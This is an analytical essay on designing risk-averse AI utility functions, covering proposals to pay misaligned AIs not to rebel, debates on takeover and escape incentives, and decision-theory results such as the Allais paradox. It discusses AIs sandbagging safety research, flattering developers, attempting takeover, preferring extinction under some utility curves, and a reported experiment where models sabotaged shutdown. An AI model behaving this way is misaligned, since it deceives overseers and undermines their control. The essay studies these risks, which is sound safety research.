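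If developers can buy an AI's loyalty for $394, though, perhaps other people can too. Forethought replies that an outsider who offers the entire universe will still lose to the developers if the AI thinks the outsider has a 50% chance of honouring the offer and the developers have a 51% chance of honouring theirs. Mallen thought that adversaries would have the advantage, since such AIs are easy to manipulate. Thornley disagreed, because developers can watch the AI closely and any message from an adversary might be one of their tests. Thornley is probably right about an AI that trusts its developers, but if the AI is 60% sure that a rival will pay it $500 and only 51% sure that its developers will keep their promise, the developers can't win it back at any price.

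Wei Dai argued that the developers are a danger to the AI. Once the AI has savings, it has much more to lose than to gain, and human error or a change in politics could wipe the savings out. Over time, this risk could add up to more than the one-off risk of an escape attempt. Dai compared the arrangement to making a scientist work by holding a treasured possession hostage.

Thornley answered that the AI is effectively short-sighted, because at any moment it wants about $400 more and cares little about anything beyond that. If it earns $10 a day, it will have the $400 in 40 days, and trying to escape would put that at risk. This is a good reply if the AI spends its pay as it arrives. But if it has saved $2,000 and has an α of 0.01, losing its savings would lower its utility about 500 million times as much as another $400 would raise it, so developers would have to encourage it to spend.

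### Would we lose the warning signs?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that cautious AIs would remove the chance of a warning shot, a failed rebellion that alerts people to the danger. Such AIs might rebel only when nobody could stop them. On LessWrong, a commenter named Ryan suggested that developers might therefore want AIs to be risk-seeking. If a takeover attempt is very unlikely to succeed, catching an AI attempting it could reduce the total risk.

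MacAskill replied that an AI revealing its misalignment in exchange for payment would have a similar effect without the damage. Thornley proposed a test that anyone with access to the AI could run. The tester gives the AI $100 and says it can spend the money freely, but also instructs it to donate to a particular charity and warns that doing anything else will count as proof of misalignment. A misaligned AI that wants the money will spend it on its own goals. Thornley also pointed out that an AI won't attempt a takeover unless it has some chance of succeeding. Using another researcher's illustrative numbers, Thornley put that minimum chance above 1%, which is a lot of risk to accept for evidence.

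Ryan still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a lab demonstration. That seems right, since an AI that keeps $100 has done nothing frightening. Ryan also said that a company may not want to deploy an AI that has just accepted a deal and so revealed itself as misaligned. The company may instead keep retraining until its models refuse deals, and the models that refuse could have worse motives. Even so, Ryan guessed that, overall, risk-averse AIs would be preferable to risk-neutral ones if developers could choose.

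### Paying for work that is hard to check

Forethought argues that payment can make a misaligned AI more useful. Such an AI may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tasks that would make a rebellion harder. Suppose that proving a safety-related conjecture would reduce the AI's chance of rebelling successfully from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, but a risk-averse AI with an α of 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

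Mallen doubted that this would work for tasks such as safety research, where even experts struggle to tell good work from bad. If developers are in effect bribing the AI, they will get work only as good as they can measure. Mallen also argued that an AI running a company with trillions of dollars can't be very risk-averse in practice. Thornley replied that the AI would be cautious only with its own money, and that its employers could design its pay to make it bolder with their money, as hedge funds do with traders.

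In Steven Byrnes's more specific version of the problem, developers ask a risk-averse AI how to align a far more powerful successor, which will destroy everyone, including the adviser, if the advice is bad. The developers pay the adviser $500 if they like the advice. An AI that cares enough about $500 to give up a rebellion may also care enough to tell the developers what they want to hear. Byrnes argued that no choice of α can solve this, because the same desire for immediate pay produces both the cooperation and the flattery.

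Thornley agreed that this follows if pay depends on whether developers like the plan, and suggested a different scheme. The AI would receive its base pay whatever it recommended, as long as it followed instructions and did nothing suspicious. It would get a bonus later if humanity survived and approved of its work. The AI would then do better by giving honest advice than by flattering developers, because its base pay would be the same and it would have a better chance of the bonus.

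The weakness of this scheme is that the base pay provides most of the utility the AI can get from money. As Thornley conceded in a later reply, an AI with $500 already has 99.3% of its maximum utility, so a bonus of any size can add at most 0.7%. The AI won't suggest an unwelcome but correct plan if doing so carries even a 0.7% risk of losing the base pay. Thornley suggested making the base pay almost unconditional or reducing it. A guaranteed $100 would still deter the AI from a rebellion with a 63% chance of success, and would leave 37% of the maximum utility for the bonus.

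With guaranteed base pay of b, the AI is deterred from rebelling when its chance of success is up to 1 − exp(−αb), and a bonus can add at most exp(−αb) of utility. These always add up to 1, so each percentage point of protection against rebellion takes a point away from the incentive to do good work, whatever the value of α.

### Is $394 a reasonable price?

A sophisticated AI might notice how odd it is to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, and abandon its caution. Forethought responds that an AI's attitudes to risk don't need to seem sensible to us. CARA agents obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can exploit them with the usual money pumps. They therefore lack one common reason to change their preferences.

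The preference also looks less strange when α is lower. Many people might take a 51% chance of $3.94 million over a 50% chance of owning the universe. Salamon mentions a similar choice between a happy life for certain and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10^100) years. Most people apparently choose the happy life.

It is less clear that an AI's other goals would support CARA preferences about money. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, can always turn a dollar into the same number of them, and acts rationally on accurate beliefs, it will be risk-neutral about dollars. Training that makes it cautious about dollars must therefore change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought expects the goals to change, because an AI that was irrational or badly misinformed would do poorly in the rest of its training.

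Wei Dai pointed out that circumstances can also make each extra dollar more valuable as an agent gets richer. In a winner-takes-all war, for example, resources are almost worthless until an agent has nearly enough to win, and then each extra dollar matters a great deal. Thornley agreed that an AI that saw its situation this way would not be risk-averse, but thought an AI was unlikely to see winning such a war as its only way to make things better.

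Michael Dickens raised a more basic doubt in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Forethought's proposal, arguing that it would be odd if developers couldn't stop a superintelligent AI from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips but could make it want to do so cautiously. Thornley was also unsure whether the training would work on a superintelligence, but replied that the chances are good enough to make it worth pursuing and are better for weaker systems. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) have begun to test such training on current models.

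## Concave utility when disaster is possible

A CARA agent's cooperation is cheap because its utility, 1 − exp(−αw), has an upper bound. But if w can fall below zero, utility has no lower bound and falls exponentially as debt grows. With an α of 0.01, a debt of $500 has a utility of about −147, a debt of $1,000 about −22,000, and a debt of $2,000 about −485 million.

The effect is drastic in the disaster test case, where an almost certain gain g comes with a one-in-a-million chance of a loss L. A CARA agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices, so we can set it to zero. Even an unlimited gain can't add more than 1 to expected utility, while the possible loss subtracts about exp(αL)/1,000,000. The agent therefore refuses the gamble, whatever the gain, once

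L ≥ (1/α) × ln 1,000,000

With an α of 0.01, this limit is about $1,382. With an α of 0.000001, it is about $13.8 million. The limit rises slowly as the loss becomes less likely. For the more cautious agent, with an α of 0.01, it is $2,763 when the chance of the loss is one in a trillion, and about $23,000 when the chance is one in 10^100.

For a gain of $10, the most the two agents would risk losing at one-in-a-million odds is about $1,146 and $2.4 million, compared with just under $10 million for a risk-neutral agent. So the less cautious agent handles small gains sensibly, but it would turn down a trillion dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $14 million, which few people with $14 million would do.

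None of this matters much if an AI cares only about its own money, can't go into debt and spends its pay as it arrives, because its utility never falls below zero and it never has much to lose. The danger comes when the AI is equally cautious about something that can go far below zero, such as human welfare.

### Red paperclips and hellish futures

Forethought illustrates the danger with an AI that values the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A dollar always buys one more blue paperclip or one fewer red one, so the AI is as cautious about this difference as it is about dollars. With an α of 0.01, it would rather have no paperclips than take a gamble that will almost certainly produce arbitrarily many blue ones but has a one-in-100-million chance of producing 2,000 red ones. The blue paperclips add at most 1 to expected utility, while the risk of red ones subtracts 4.85.

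According to Forethought, an AI with this attitude to human welfare might go beyond refusing slightly risky instructions and try to drive humanity extinct, to guard against a small risk of something worse. For example, if extinction counts as zero and α is 0.01 per unit of welfare, the AI prefers extinction to a near-certain utopia with a one-in-a-million chance of a future 1,400 units below zero. Other goals cause similar problems. An AI that wants to produce safety research might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a disaster wiping out that research.

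### Softening a disaster instead of preventing it

Forethought argues that such an AI would not seize power to rule out catastrophes, because CARA agents care almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it.

The AI again chooses between a rebellion with a 50% chance of success and a 51% chance of $394, but now there is also an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe. Payment wouldn't, but it would let the AI make 394 blue paperclips to help offset the red ones.

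| | No catastrophe | Mitigated catastrophe | Unmitigated catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Cooperate | 80% | 10.2% | 9.8% |

Cooperating doubles the chance of catastrophe, yet the AI still prefers it. The 394 blue paperclips multiply the disutility of the catastrophe by exp(−3.94), or about 0.019, so a 10.2% chance of a mitigated catastrophe is only as bad as a 0.198% chance of an unmitigated one. Adding the 9.8% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe makes cooperation as bad as a 9.998% chance of unmitigated catastrophe, which is slightly less bad than the 10% chance from rebelling.

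In general, when the possible catastrophe is large, the AI cooperates if the payment x satisfies

x > (1/α) × ln( P(mitigated | cooperate) / [P(unmitigated | rebel) − P(unmitigated | cooperate)] )

In the example, the fraction is 10.2% divided by 0.2%, or 51, so the payment must exceed $393.18. This threshold is the same as when no catastrophe was possible, and it doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe is.

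This is reassuring about rebellion, but it is a strange attitude to disasters. The 394 blue paperclips remove 98% of the disutility of 2,000 red ones, and they would remove the same share if there were two billion. An AI that cared about human welfare in this way would consider a small improvement to a hellish future almost as good as preventing that future.

### Does the payment arrive in the bad worlds?

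The argument works only if the AI can expect its payment even when the catastrophe happens. Forethought's example makes payment and catastrophe independent, so the AI has a 51% chance of payment either way. But a war that devastated the world might also bankrupt the company that owes the money.

Suppose instead that the chance of payment is 45% if the catastrophe happens and 52.5% if it doesn't, which still averages 51%. Cooperation now brings an 11% chance of unmitigated catastrophe (55% of 20%), while rebellion still brings 10%, so the AI rebels no matter how large the payment is.

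The timing of payments also matters, since a wage of 10 cents a day is worth about $394 only if it continues for decades. If a catastrophe would end the payments after a year, the AI could collect only about $36 first. This would reduce the disutility of the catastrophe by about 30%, and the AI in the example would rebel. Paying just over a dollar a day would fix this cheaply by delivering the $394 within the year.

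The AI's chance of being paid if a catastrophe occurs also affects whether it obeys risky instructions. Suppose that obeying makes a catastrophe k times as likely, disobeying forfeits the pay, and the AI has probability m of receiving and spending its pay if a catastrophe occurs. The AI then obeys if k is less than about 1/(1 − m). According to Forethought, it tolerates a doubling of the risk when m is 50% and a tenfold increase when m is 90%.

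The hardest cases are those where the original risk is tiny. If an instruction raises the risk of catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million, catastrophe becomes 1,000 times as likely, so the AI will obey only if it is more than 99.9% sure it will be paid in the bad worlds. Forethought acknowledges that the argument doesn't completely solve the problem.

It therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation. Rules, laws and human instructions should constrain any concern the AI has for welfare. Companies already aim for something closer to constrained instruction-following. For an AI with that goal, a catastrophe is an outcome in which it disobeys in some terrible way, which it can best avoid by obeying. The advice is sensible, but it means that when disaster is possible, the AI's safety depends mostly on the constraints rather than the utility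 curve.

### Ripple effects

Even a small payment can have large, unpredictable consequences. An AI that spends $394 on paperclips will slightly change where some people are, and eventually which children they conceive. Those children will start different companies and buy different products, so the long-run number of paperclips could change a great deal. An AI that controlled the world could shield its paperclips from these effects, so its dislike of variance seems to favour rebellion.

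Forethought models this by adding a random quantity Y, drawn independently each time, to every outcome except a successful rebellion. Let M be E[exp(−αY)], the factor by which the extra uncertainty multiplies the exponential term in the AI's utility. If a successful rebellion would yield 1,000 paperclips, the AI cooperates when

exp(−αx) < 0.01/0.51 + 0.5 × exp(−1,000α) / (0.51 × M)

Without the extra uncertainty, M is 1 and the price is $392.95, as before. As M grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, which raises the price by at most 23 cents. The increase is small because the same ripple effects apply to a failed rebellion, and rebellion is slightly more likely to fail than cooperation is to go unpaid.

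This calculation assumes that M is finite, which isn't true if huge losses are likely enough.

### The dismal theorem

Infinite expectations can arise from ordinary uncertainty about how variable the world is. Weitzman drew attention to this problem with the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

The theorem concerns power utility of consumption c, which has constant relative risk aversion γ. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), which grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose that γ is 2 and consumption today is 1. Consumption has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling to a tenth, a one-in-10,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, a one-in-100,000 chance of falling to a thousandth, and so on. Marginal utility in these cases is 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so they contribute 0.1, 1 and 10 to expected marginal utility. Each contribution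 is ten times the one before, so the total is infinite. A society with this utility function should give up almost anything today to guarantee itself one more unit of consumption in the future.

Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary can lead to probabilities that follow this pattern. Let y be the logarithm of consumption, so that marginal utility is exp(−γy). If y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, extreme falls are so rare that expected marginal utility is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be larger than they estimate. Under standard assumptions, allowing for this turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of y. As y falls, marginal utility grows exponentially, which is faster than the tails shrink, so expected marginal utility is infinite for every positive γ.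 Weitzman calls this effect "tail fattening" and finds that it persists even after people update their beliefs on the evidence.

The mathematics is the same for a CARA agent, with dollars in place of y and α in place of γ. If an AI estimates the spread of its gains and losses from data, and its losses have no limit, it may find that every risky option has an expected utility of minus infinity. It will then take any option without this uncertainty, however poor, and if there is none, it cannot use expected utility to choose.

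The economist Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and risk aversion. This is an effective reply to the claim that expected losses are infinite. If consumption can't fall below some minimum, for instance, marginal utility has a maximum and its expected value is finite.

But the answer may then depend heavily on which minimum the analyst chooses. In the example above, lowering it from a thousandth to a millionth of today's consumption raises expected marginal utility from about 13 to about 12,000. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. That emphasis seems right, because a calculation can be extremely sensitive to unlikely disasters without producing an infinite answer.

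### Putting a floor under utility

A designer can rule out infinite expectations by giving the utility function a floor as well as a ceiling. This also prevents very unlikely disasters from outweighing every gain. If the ceiling is 1 unit above the agent's present utility and the floor is fewer than a million units below it, some gain will be large enough to justify a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome.

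However, a utility function that approaches a floor has to flatten out, so the agent barely distinguishes between disasters of very different sizes. Suppose an agent gives D deaths a utility of exp(−D/1,000,000) − 1. Ten million deaths have a utility of about −0.99995, and eight billion have a utility of almost exactly −1. This agent would choose a gamble with a 99.99% chance of human extinction and a 0.01% chance of no deaths over the certain loss of ten million lives, because the gamble has a higher expected utility, about −0.9999.

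The designer could replace the million in the formula with 100 billion. The function would then be nearly linear up to eight billion deaths, so the agent would distinguish well between disasters of any size possible today. But it would also be nearly risk-neutral about them, and the old problem would return at larger stakes, for example if the designer wanted the agent to count the loss of future generations.

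### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that difficulties of this kind also arise outside expected utility theory. In their example, you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. You accept, and he offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and seems clearly worth the small extra risk. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

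The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any payoff that the agent is certain to receive.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. There is then a better deal with a slightly lower probability.
3. Repeat this until the probability is as close to zero as you like, which takes a finite number of deals.
4. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers the last deal to the first.

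An agent that accepts the conclusion is reckless, because it will give up any sure payoff for a tiny chance of a large enough one. An agent that rejects the assumption in step 2 is timid, because it sometimes refuses a slight fall in probability no matter how much the payoff increases. The remaining possibility is an agent with intransitive preferences, which likes every swap but prefers the first ticket to the last. The devil can lead this agent through the deals, charge it to go back to the start, and repeat this until its money runs out.

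An expected utility maximiser is timid about gains if its utility has a ceiling and reckless about them otherwise. The same is true of losses, with a floor in place of the ceiling. A risk-neutral agent's utility has neither, so it is reckless about both. A CARA agent's utility has a ceiling but no floor. It is therefore timid about gains, which is why it cooperates for so little in return, and reckless about losses, which is why it gives up utopia to avoid a few red paperclips.

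### The costs of timidity

Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is implausible for many kinds of goods. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 lives instead, but with a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves only 999. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives if it works and none if it malfunctions. Each change seems a clear improvement, but a timid agent may have to say that the original machine was at least as good as the final one.

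Timid agents can also be absurdly cautious at ordinary odds. Consider an agent facing a coin flip that brings 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent won't accept one extra second of misery on tails to increase the happy years on heads to 10^80.

Another objection is that events the agent can't influence may affect how it values its options. If enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world may already be near the ceiling, so helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty will seem to add almost nothing. CARA avoids the simplest version of this problem, because a fixed number of distant lives doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

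CARA utility doesn't avoid the more complicated version of the problem that Beckstead and Thomas describe, in which the distant lives are uncertain. Suppose that 2,800 happy people exist in another galaxy with probability p. The agent's first option is to create as many happy people here as it likes, but this works only if the distant people exist. Its second option is to create just 2,800 people, and this works only in an event where the distant people don't exist, which has a probability a trillion times smaller than p. With an α of 0.01 per life, a CARA agent prefers the second option.

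This preference favours a long shot, which timidity was meant to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which a utopia's historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A timid agent may pass up a modest benefit for everyone alive and choose an action that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real. If the past was good, utility is already near its ceiling, so further benefits add little.

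### The costs of recklessness

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless agent prefers a 1-in-2 chance of some payoff to its starting amount, a 1-in-4 chance of some better payoff to the first for certain, a 1-in-8 chance of a still better payoff to the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble can combine all these chances. If the agent has transitive preferences and never ranks an option below another that can't turn out better, it must prefer this gamble to every one of the gamble's possible outcomes, so whatever it wins, it would rather give the winnings back and play again.

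A reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that spends nearly all its resources searching for a way to achieve infinite value, when it could have built a utopia. Its researchers grow more confident that the search is hopeless, but they keep going because they never become certain.

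Hayden Wilkinson (2022) nevertheless defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. An agent that rejects it may need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before it can decide what to do today. An agent that avoids this dependence on the past may instead have to choose one option while knowing that it would prefer the other no matter what it learned about the past. Beckstead and Thomas add that our intuitions about enormous numbers may be unreliable. In real life, we would also doubt anyone who offered us 10^50,000 happy years, and those doubts may influence our reaction to thought experiments that tell us to set them aside.

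It may also be hard to keep an agent from being reckless if it is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose the agent and all the theories it finds possible rank gambles by expected utility, and the agent respects any ranking on which all the theories agree. A theorem of John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If any of those functions has no ceiling, the sum has none either, so even a little credence in one reckless theory makes the agent reckless. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that this could count as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way.

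### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another response is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter. An agent that did this could turn down the devil's last ticket even if its utility had no upper bound.

The simple version of the rule fails because it depends on how finely we describe outcomes. An agent may have a 50% chance of ten happy years, but each precise way those years could go is extremely improbable. If we describe outcomes that precisely, an agent that ignores every improbable outcome will ignore the entire 50% chance.

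Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having the agent ignore the most extreme outcomes, except to break ties. For example, it might ignore the best outcomes whose combined probability is less than one in 100,000, and do the same for the worst. This version gives sensible answers at moderate odds, but not near the threshold, where the agent would prefer a chance just above the threshold of saving one life to a chance just below it of saving 10^80 lives.

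For losses, the results are worse. The agent would choose a chance of human extinction just below the threshold over a slightly greater chance of a single death. In the disaster test case, it would ignore the one-in-a-million chance of L, however bad L was. If it ignored a million independent risks of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

### Putting catastrophe first

At the opposite extreme, a designer could rank avoiding catastrophe above everything else, as Bartha and DesRoches do in their model of precaution. The agent gives each option two scores, the probability of catastrophe and the expected utility of everything else. It compares the second scores only if the first are equal. Mathematicians call such a utility non-Archimedean, because no amount of ordinary value can add up to the value of avoiding a catastrophe. The agent violates the continuity axiom but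 can still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

If L counts as a catastrophe, this agent refuses every gain in the disaster test case, and it would do the same if the chance of L were one in 10^100. It also distinguishes poorly between catastrophes unless the designer adds more levels of priority. The main problem is that almost every action slightly changes the probability of some catastrophe. Two options would hardly ever carry exactly the same probability, so the agent would work only to reduce it and neglect all its other aims.

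Treating small differences in risk as ties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent ignores differences of less than one in a million. Option A carries no risk, B carries a risk of 0.9 in a million and pays more, and C carries a risk of 1.8 in a million and pays more still. The agent prefers B to A and C to B because of the money, but it prefers A to C because of the risk. Its preferences are intransitive, and someone could exploit them.

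*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies the idea to the narrower problem of making an AI shut down when told to. It cites an experiment in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Benavoli and colleagues start with an AI whose utility is the sum of a task score and a shutdown score. If the shutdown score is always higher for staying on, the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is always higher for shutting down, the AI has a reason to get them to press it. The score must therefore depend on the person's instruction. Even then, a valuable enough task could outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience, so Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute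 priority over the task.

If the task score has both a floor and a ceiling, a finite penalty larger than the gap between them is enough to stop the AI from deliberately evading shutdown. The AI would still accept a small enough chance of evading shutdown by accident, which is probably desirable in a useful machine.

Still, absolute priority works better for obeying shutdown instructions than for avoiding catastrophe. Most of what an AI does has nothing to do with evading shutdown, so its options usually tie on that criterion and the task can decide between them. This holds only if the priority applies to the AI's own present acts. An AI that tried to minimise the probability of ever evading shutdown would find tiny differences between almost all its options, so the task would almost never affect its choices.

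## Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

A designer can also keep the utility function the same and change how much weight each outcome gets. The agent may then value the millionth dollar as much as the first, but it gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. Economists began developing such rules partly because of a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

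### The Allais paradox

Imagine drawing one ticket from a hundred. The first choice is between gambles A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) notes that most people prefer A to B. Many of the same people prefer C to D. They won't give up a sure $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But when they will probably win nothing either way, they accept the extra 1% risk of winning nothing.

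No utility function fits both preferences. Writing the prizes in millions, an expected utility maximiser prefers A to B only if

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5). It prefers C to D only if

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), which is the opposite inequality. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever gamble the agent picks. The independence axiom therefore requires the agent to ignore them.

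Making both Allais choices is common but far from universal. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) describes two experiments, published by Kenneth MacCrimmon in 1968, in which roughly 40% of subjects made both choices. MacCrimmon also showed subjects a written argument for each side. In one experiment 80% judged the argument for the Allais choices more logical, and in the other 50% did.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

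If an agent reduces the influence of good outcomes by replacing every probability with a smaller weight, such as its square, it can prefer a sure amount to a gamble that can't turn out worse. A sure $100 would be worth $100, but a coin flip between $100 and $101 would be worth ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101, or about $50.

John Quiggin's 1982 solution was to apply the weights to the chance of doing at least a certain amount better. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, and adds each improvement in turn:

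V = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better, P₃ the probability of getting the third-worst or better, and so on. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the agent discounts every improvement on the worst outcome. Lara Buchak calls this rule risk-weighted expected utility and defends it as a standard of rationality in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*.

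Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². If p is the chance that one play of a gamble reaches a given level of utility, then p² is the chance that two independent plays both reach it. The agent therefore values a gamble at the average utility of the worse of two independent plays.

Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. A is then worth 1, while B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. C is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and D is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. The agent prefers A to B and C to D.

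The reversal happens because ticket 1 changes rank. An outcome's weight depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. In the first choice, ticket 1 is the worst ticket in B, so its weight is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. In the second, tickets 12–100 also pay nothing. Choosing D over C means giving up the million on ticket 1, but that million has a weight of only 0.11² − 0.10², or 0.21%. Tickets 2–11 have a weight of 1% in both choices.

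The agent still satisfies part of the independence axiom. If two gambles share an outcome on the same tickets, changing that outcome doesn't affect the agent's preference between them, as long as the change doesn't alter the order of the tickets in either gamble. If tickets 12–100 in C and D carried a $10,000 fine, for example, they would still rank last in both gambles and add the same amount to each gamble's value, so the agent would still prefer C. Economists call this weaker requirement comonotonic independence.

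The rule doesn't guarantee the Allais pattern. With r(p) = p², the pattern occurs only if the utility gain from $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times the gain from $1 million. If utility is linear in money, the ratio is 5 and the agent chooses B. Raising the exponent from 2 to 2.3 would restore the pattern.

### The rule at small and large stakes

Suppose an agent has linear utility and r(p) = p². In the everyday bet, it loses $100 at worst and has a 50% chance of doing $210 better, so it values the bet at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50 and refuses. To accept a 50–50 bet with a possible loss of L, it requires a gain of at least 3L, which means $300 for a $100 loss and $3 million for a $1 million loss.

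This avoids the extreme caution about large bets that Rabin's theorem derives from concave utility. With r(p) = p², the risk premium on a coin flip is a quarter of the difference between the two outcomes, so it shrinks in proportion to the stakes rather than to their square. An agent can therefore refuse small bets and still risk $2,000 for a fortune. Thoma and Weisberg point out that r(p) = p² is still extremely cautious, since the agent would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299, which few people would. But an r(½) just below about 0.476 is enough to make an agent refuse the everyday bet. If r(½) is 0.47, the agent will risk $100 to win $113 on a coin flip, and $1 million to win $1.13 million.

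Risk weighting helps much less in the long-shot case. The agent accepts a 51% chance of x over a 50% chance of W only if 0.51² × x exceeds 0.50² × W, so x must be more than 96% of W, compared with 98% for a risk-neutral agent. The difference is small because the weighting reduces the value of the uncertain payment almost as much as it reduces the value of a chance at successful rebellion.

Risk-weighted utility deters rebellion better if the agent trusts its developers to pay it or is unlikely to win. For example, consider an agent whose utility is linear in money and who squares the probability of the better outcome. If rebelling gave it a 50% chance of winning a prize, it would cooperate for a guaranteed payment of 25% of that prize. If it had a 1% chance of winning a trillion dollars by rebelling and a 99% chance of being paid for cooperating, it would cooperate for about $102 million,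 whereas a risk-neutral agent would want $10.1 billion. But linear utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize would still outweigh any payment.

In the disaster case, the agent has a 99.9999% chance of getting the gain g, and squaring this gives 99.9998%. The one-in-a-million loss L is therefore weighted at twice its probability. For a gain of $10, the agent will risk just under $5 million, half as much as a risk-neutral agent would. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths as equivalent to 16,000 certain deaths instead of 8,000. This seems a small adjustment for an agent that won't accept a coin flip unless the possible gain is at least three times the possible loss.

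### Choosing another weighting function

The agent's choice depends on a different part of r in each case: for coin flips, on r(½); for the long shot, on the ratio of r(0.50) to r(0.51); and for unlikely disasters, on how steeply r rises just before it reaches 1.

| Weighting r(p) | Gain needed to risk $100 on a coin flip | Payment needed in the long shot | Weight of a one-in-a-million disaster |
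|---|---|---|---|
| p | $100 | 98.0% of W | 1 in a million |
| p^1.1 | $114 | 97.8% of W | 1.1 in a million |
| p² | $300 | 96.1% of W | 2 in a million |
| p³ | $700 | 94.2% of W | 3 in a million |
| 1 − √(1 − p) | $241 | 97.6% of W | 1,000 in a million |

The last function gives disasters much more weight than p² does, and makes the agent slightly bolder about coin flips. But it overcorrects. When the chance of loss is one in a million, the agent won't risk more than $9,990 to gain $10. If it valued a person's life at $10 million, it would want about $10,000 before letting that person cross a street at a one-in-a-million risk of death.

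No smooth, moderate function has much effect on how the agent treats the long shot. To bring the price down to 1% of W, r(0.51) would have to be a hundred times r(0.50), so the agent would value a 51% chance of any prize a hundred times as highly as a 50% chance. A designer could instead set r to zero up to some probability, so that the agent ignored all but its worst outcomes. CVaR, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, is one example.

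Adding a concave utility function works better. If the agent combines r(p) = p² with CARA utility and an α of 0.000001, it takes the long shot when the payment x satisfies 0.2601 × (1 − exp(−αx)) > 0.25. A payment of about $3.25 million is enough, compared with $3.93 million without the weighting. Almost all of the deterrence comes from the ceiling on utility, while the weighting makes the agent refuse the everyday bet, which it would accept with the utility curve alone.

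The drawback is that this agent is even more cautious at high stakes than the CARA agent, which some may already find too timid about large losses. The most the agent will risk at even odds, whatever the prize, falls from $693,000 to $288,000. Its limit for a one-in-a-million chance of loss falls only slightly, from $13.8 million to $13.1 million.

### Caution that fades with background risk

In *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2006), a draft of a paper they published in 2008, Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal ask whether Rabin's argument also applies to theories that give up the independence axiom. They first sharpen Rabin's result for expected utility. An agent that refuses the everyday bet over a $30,000 range of wealth must, at the top of that range, refuse a gamble that almost always wins $1 million but has a 1-in-1,700 chance of losing $30,000. They then prove similar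 results for many rival theories, subject to conditions on how the agent's caution changes from one gamble to another.

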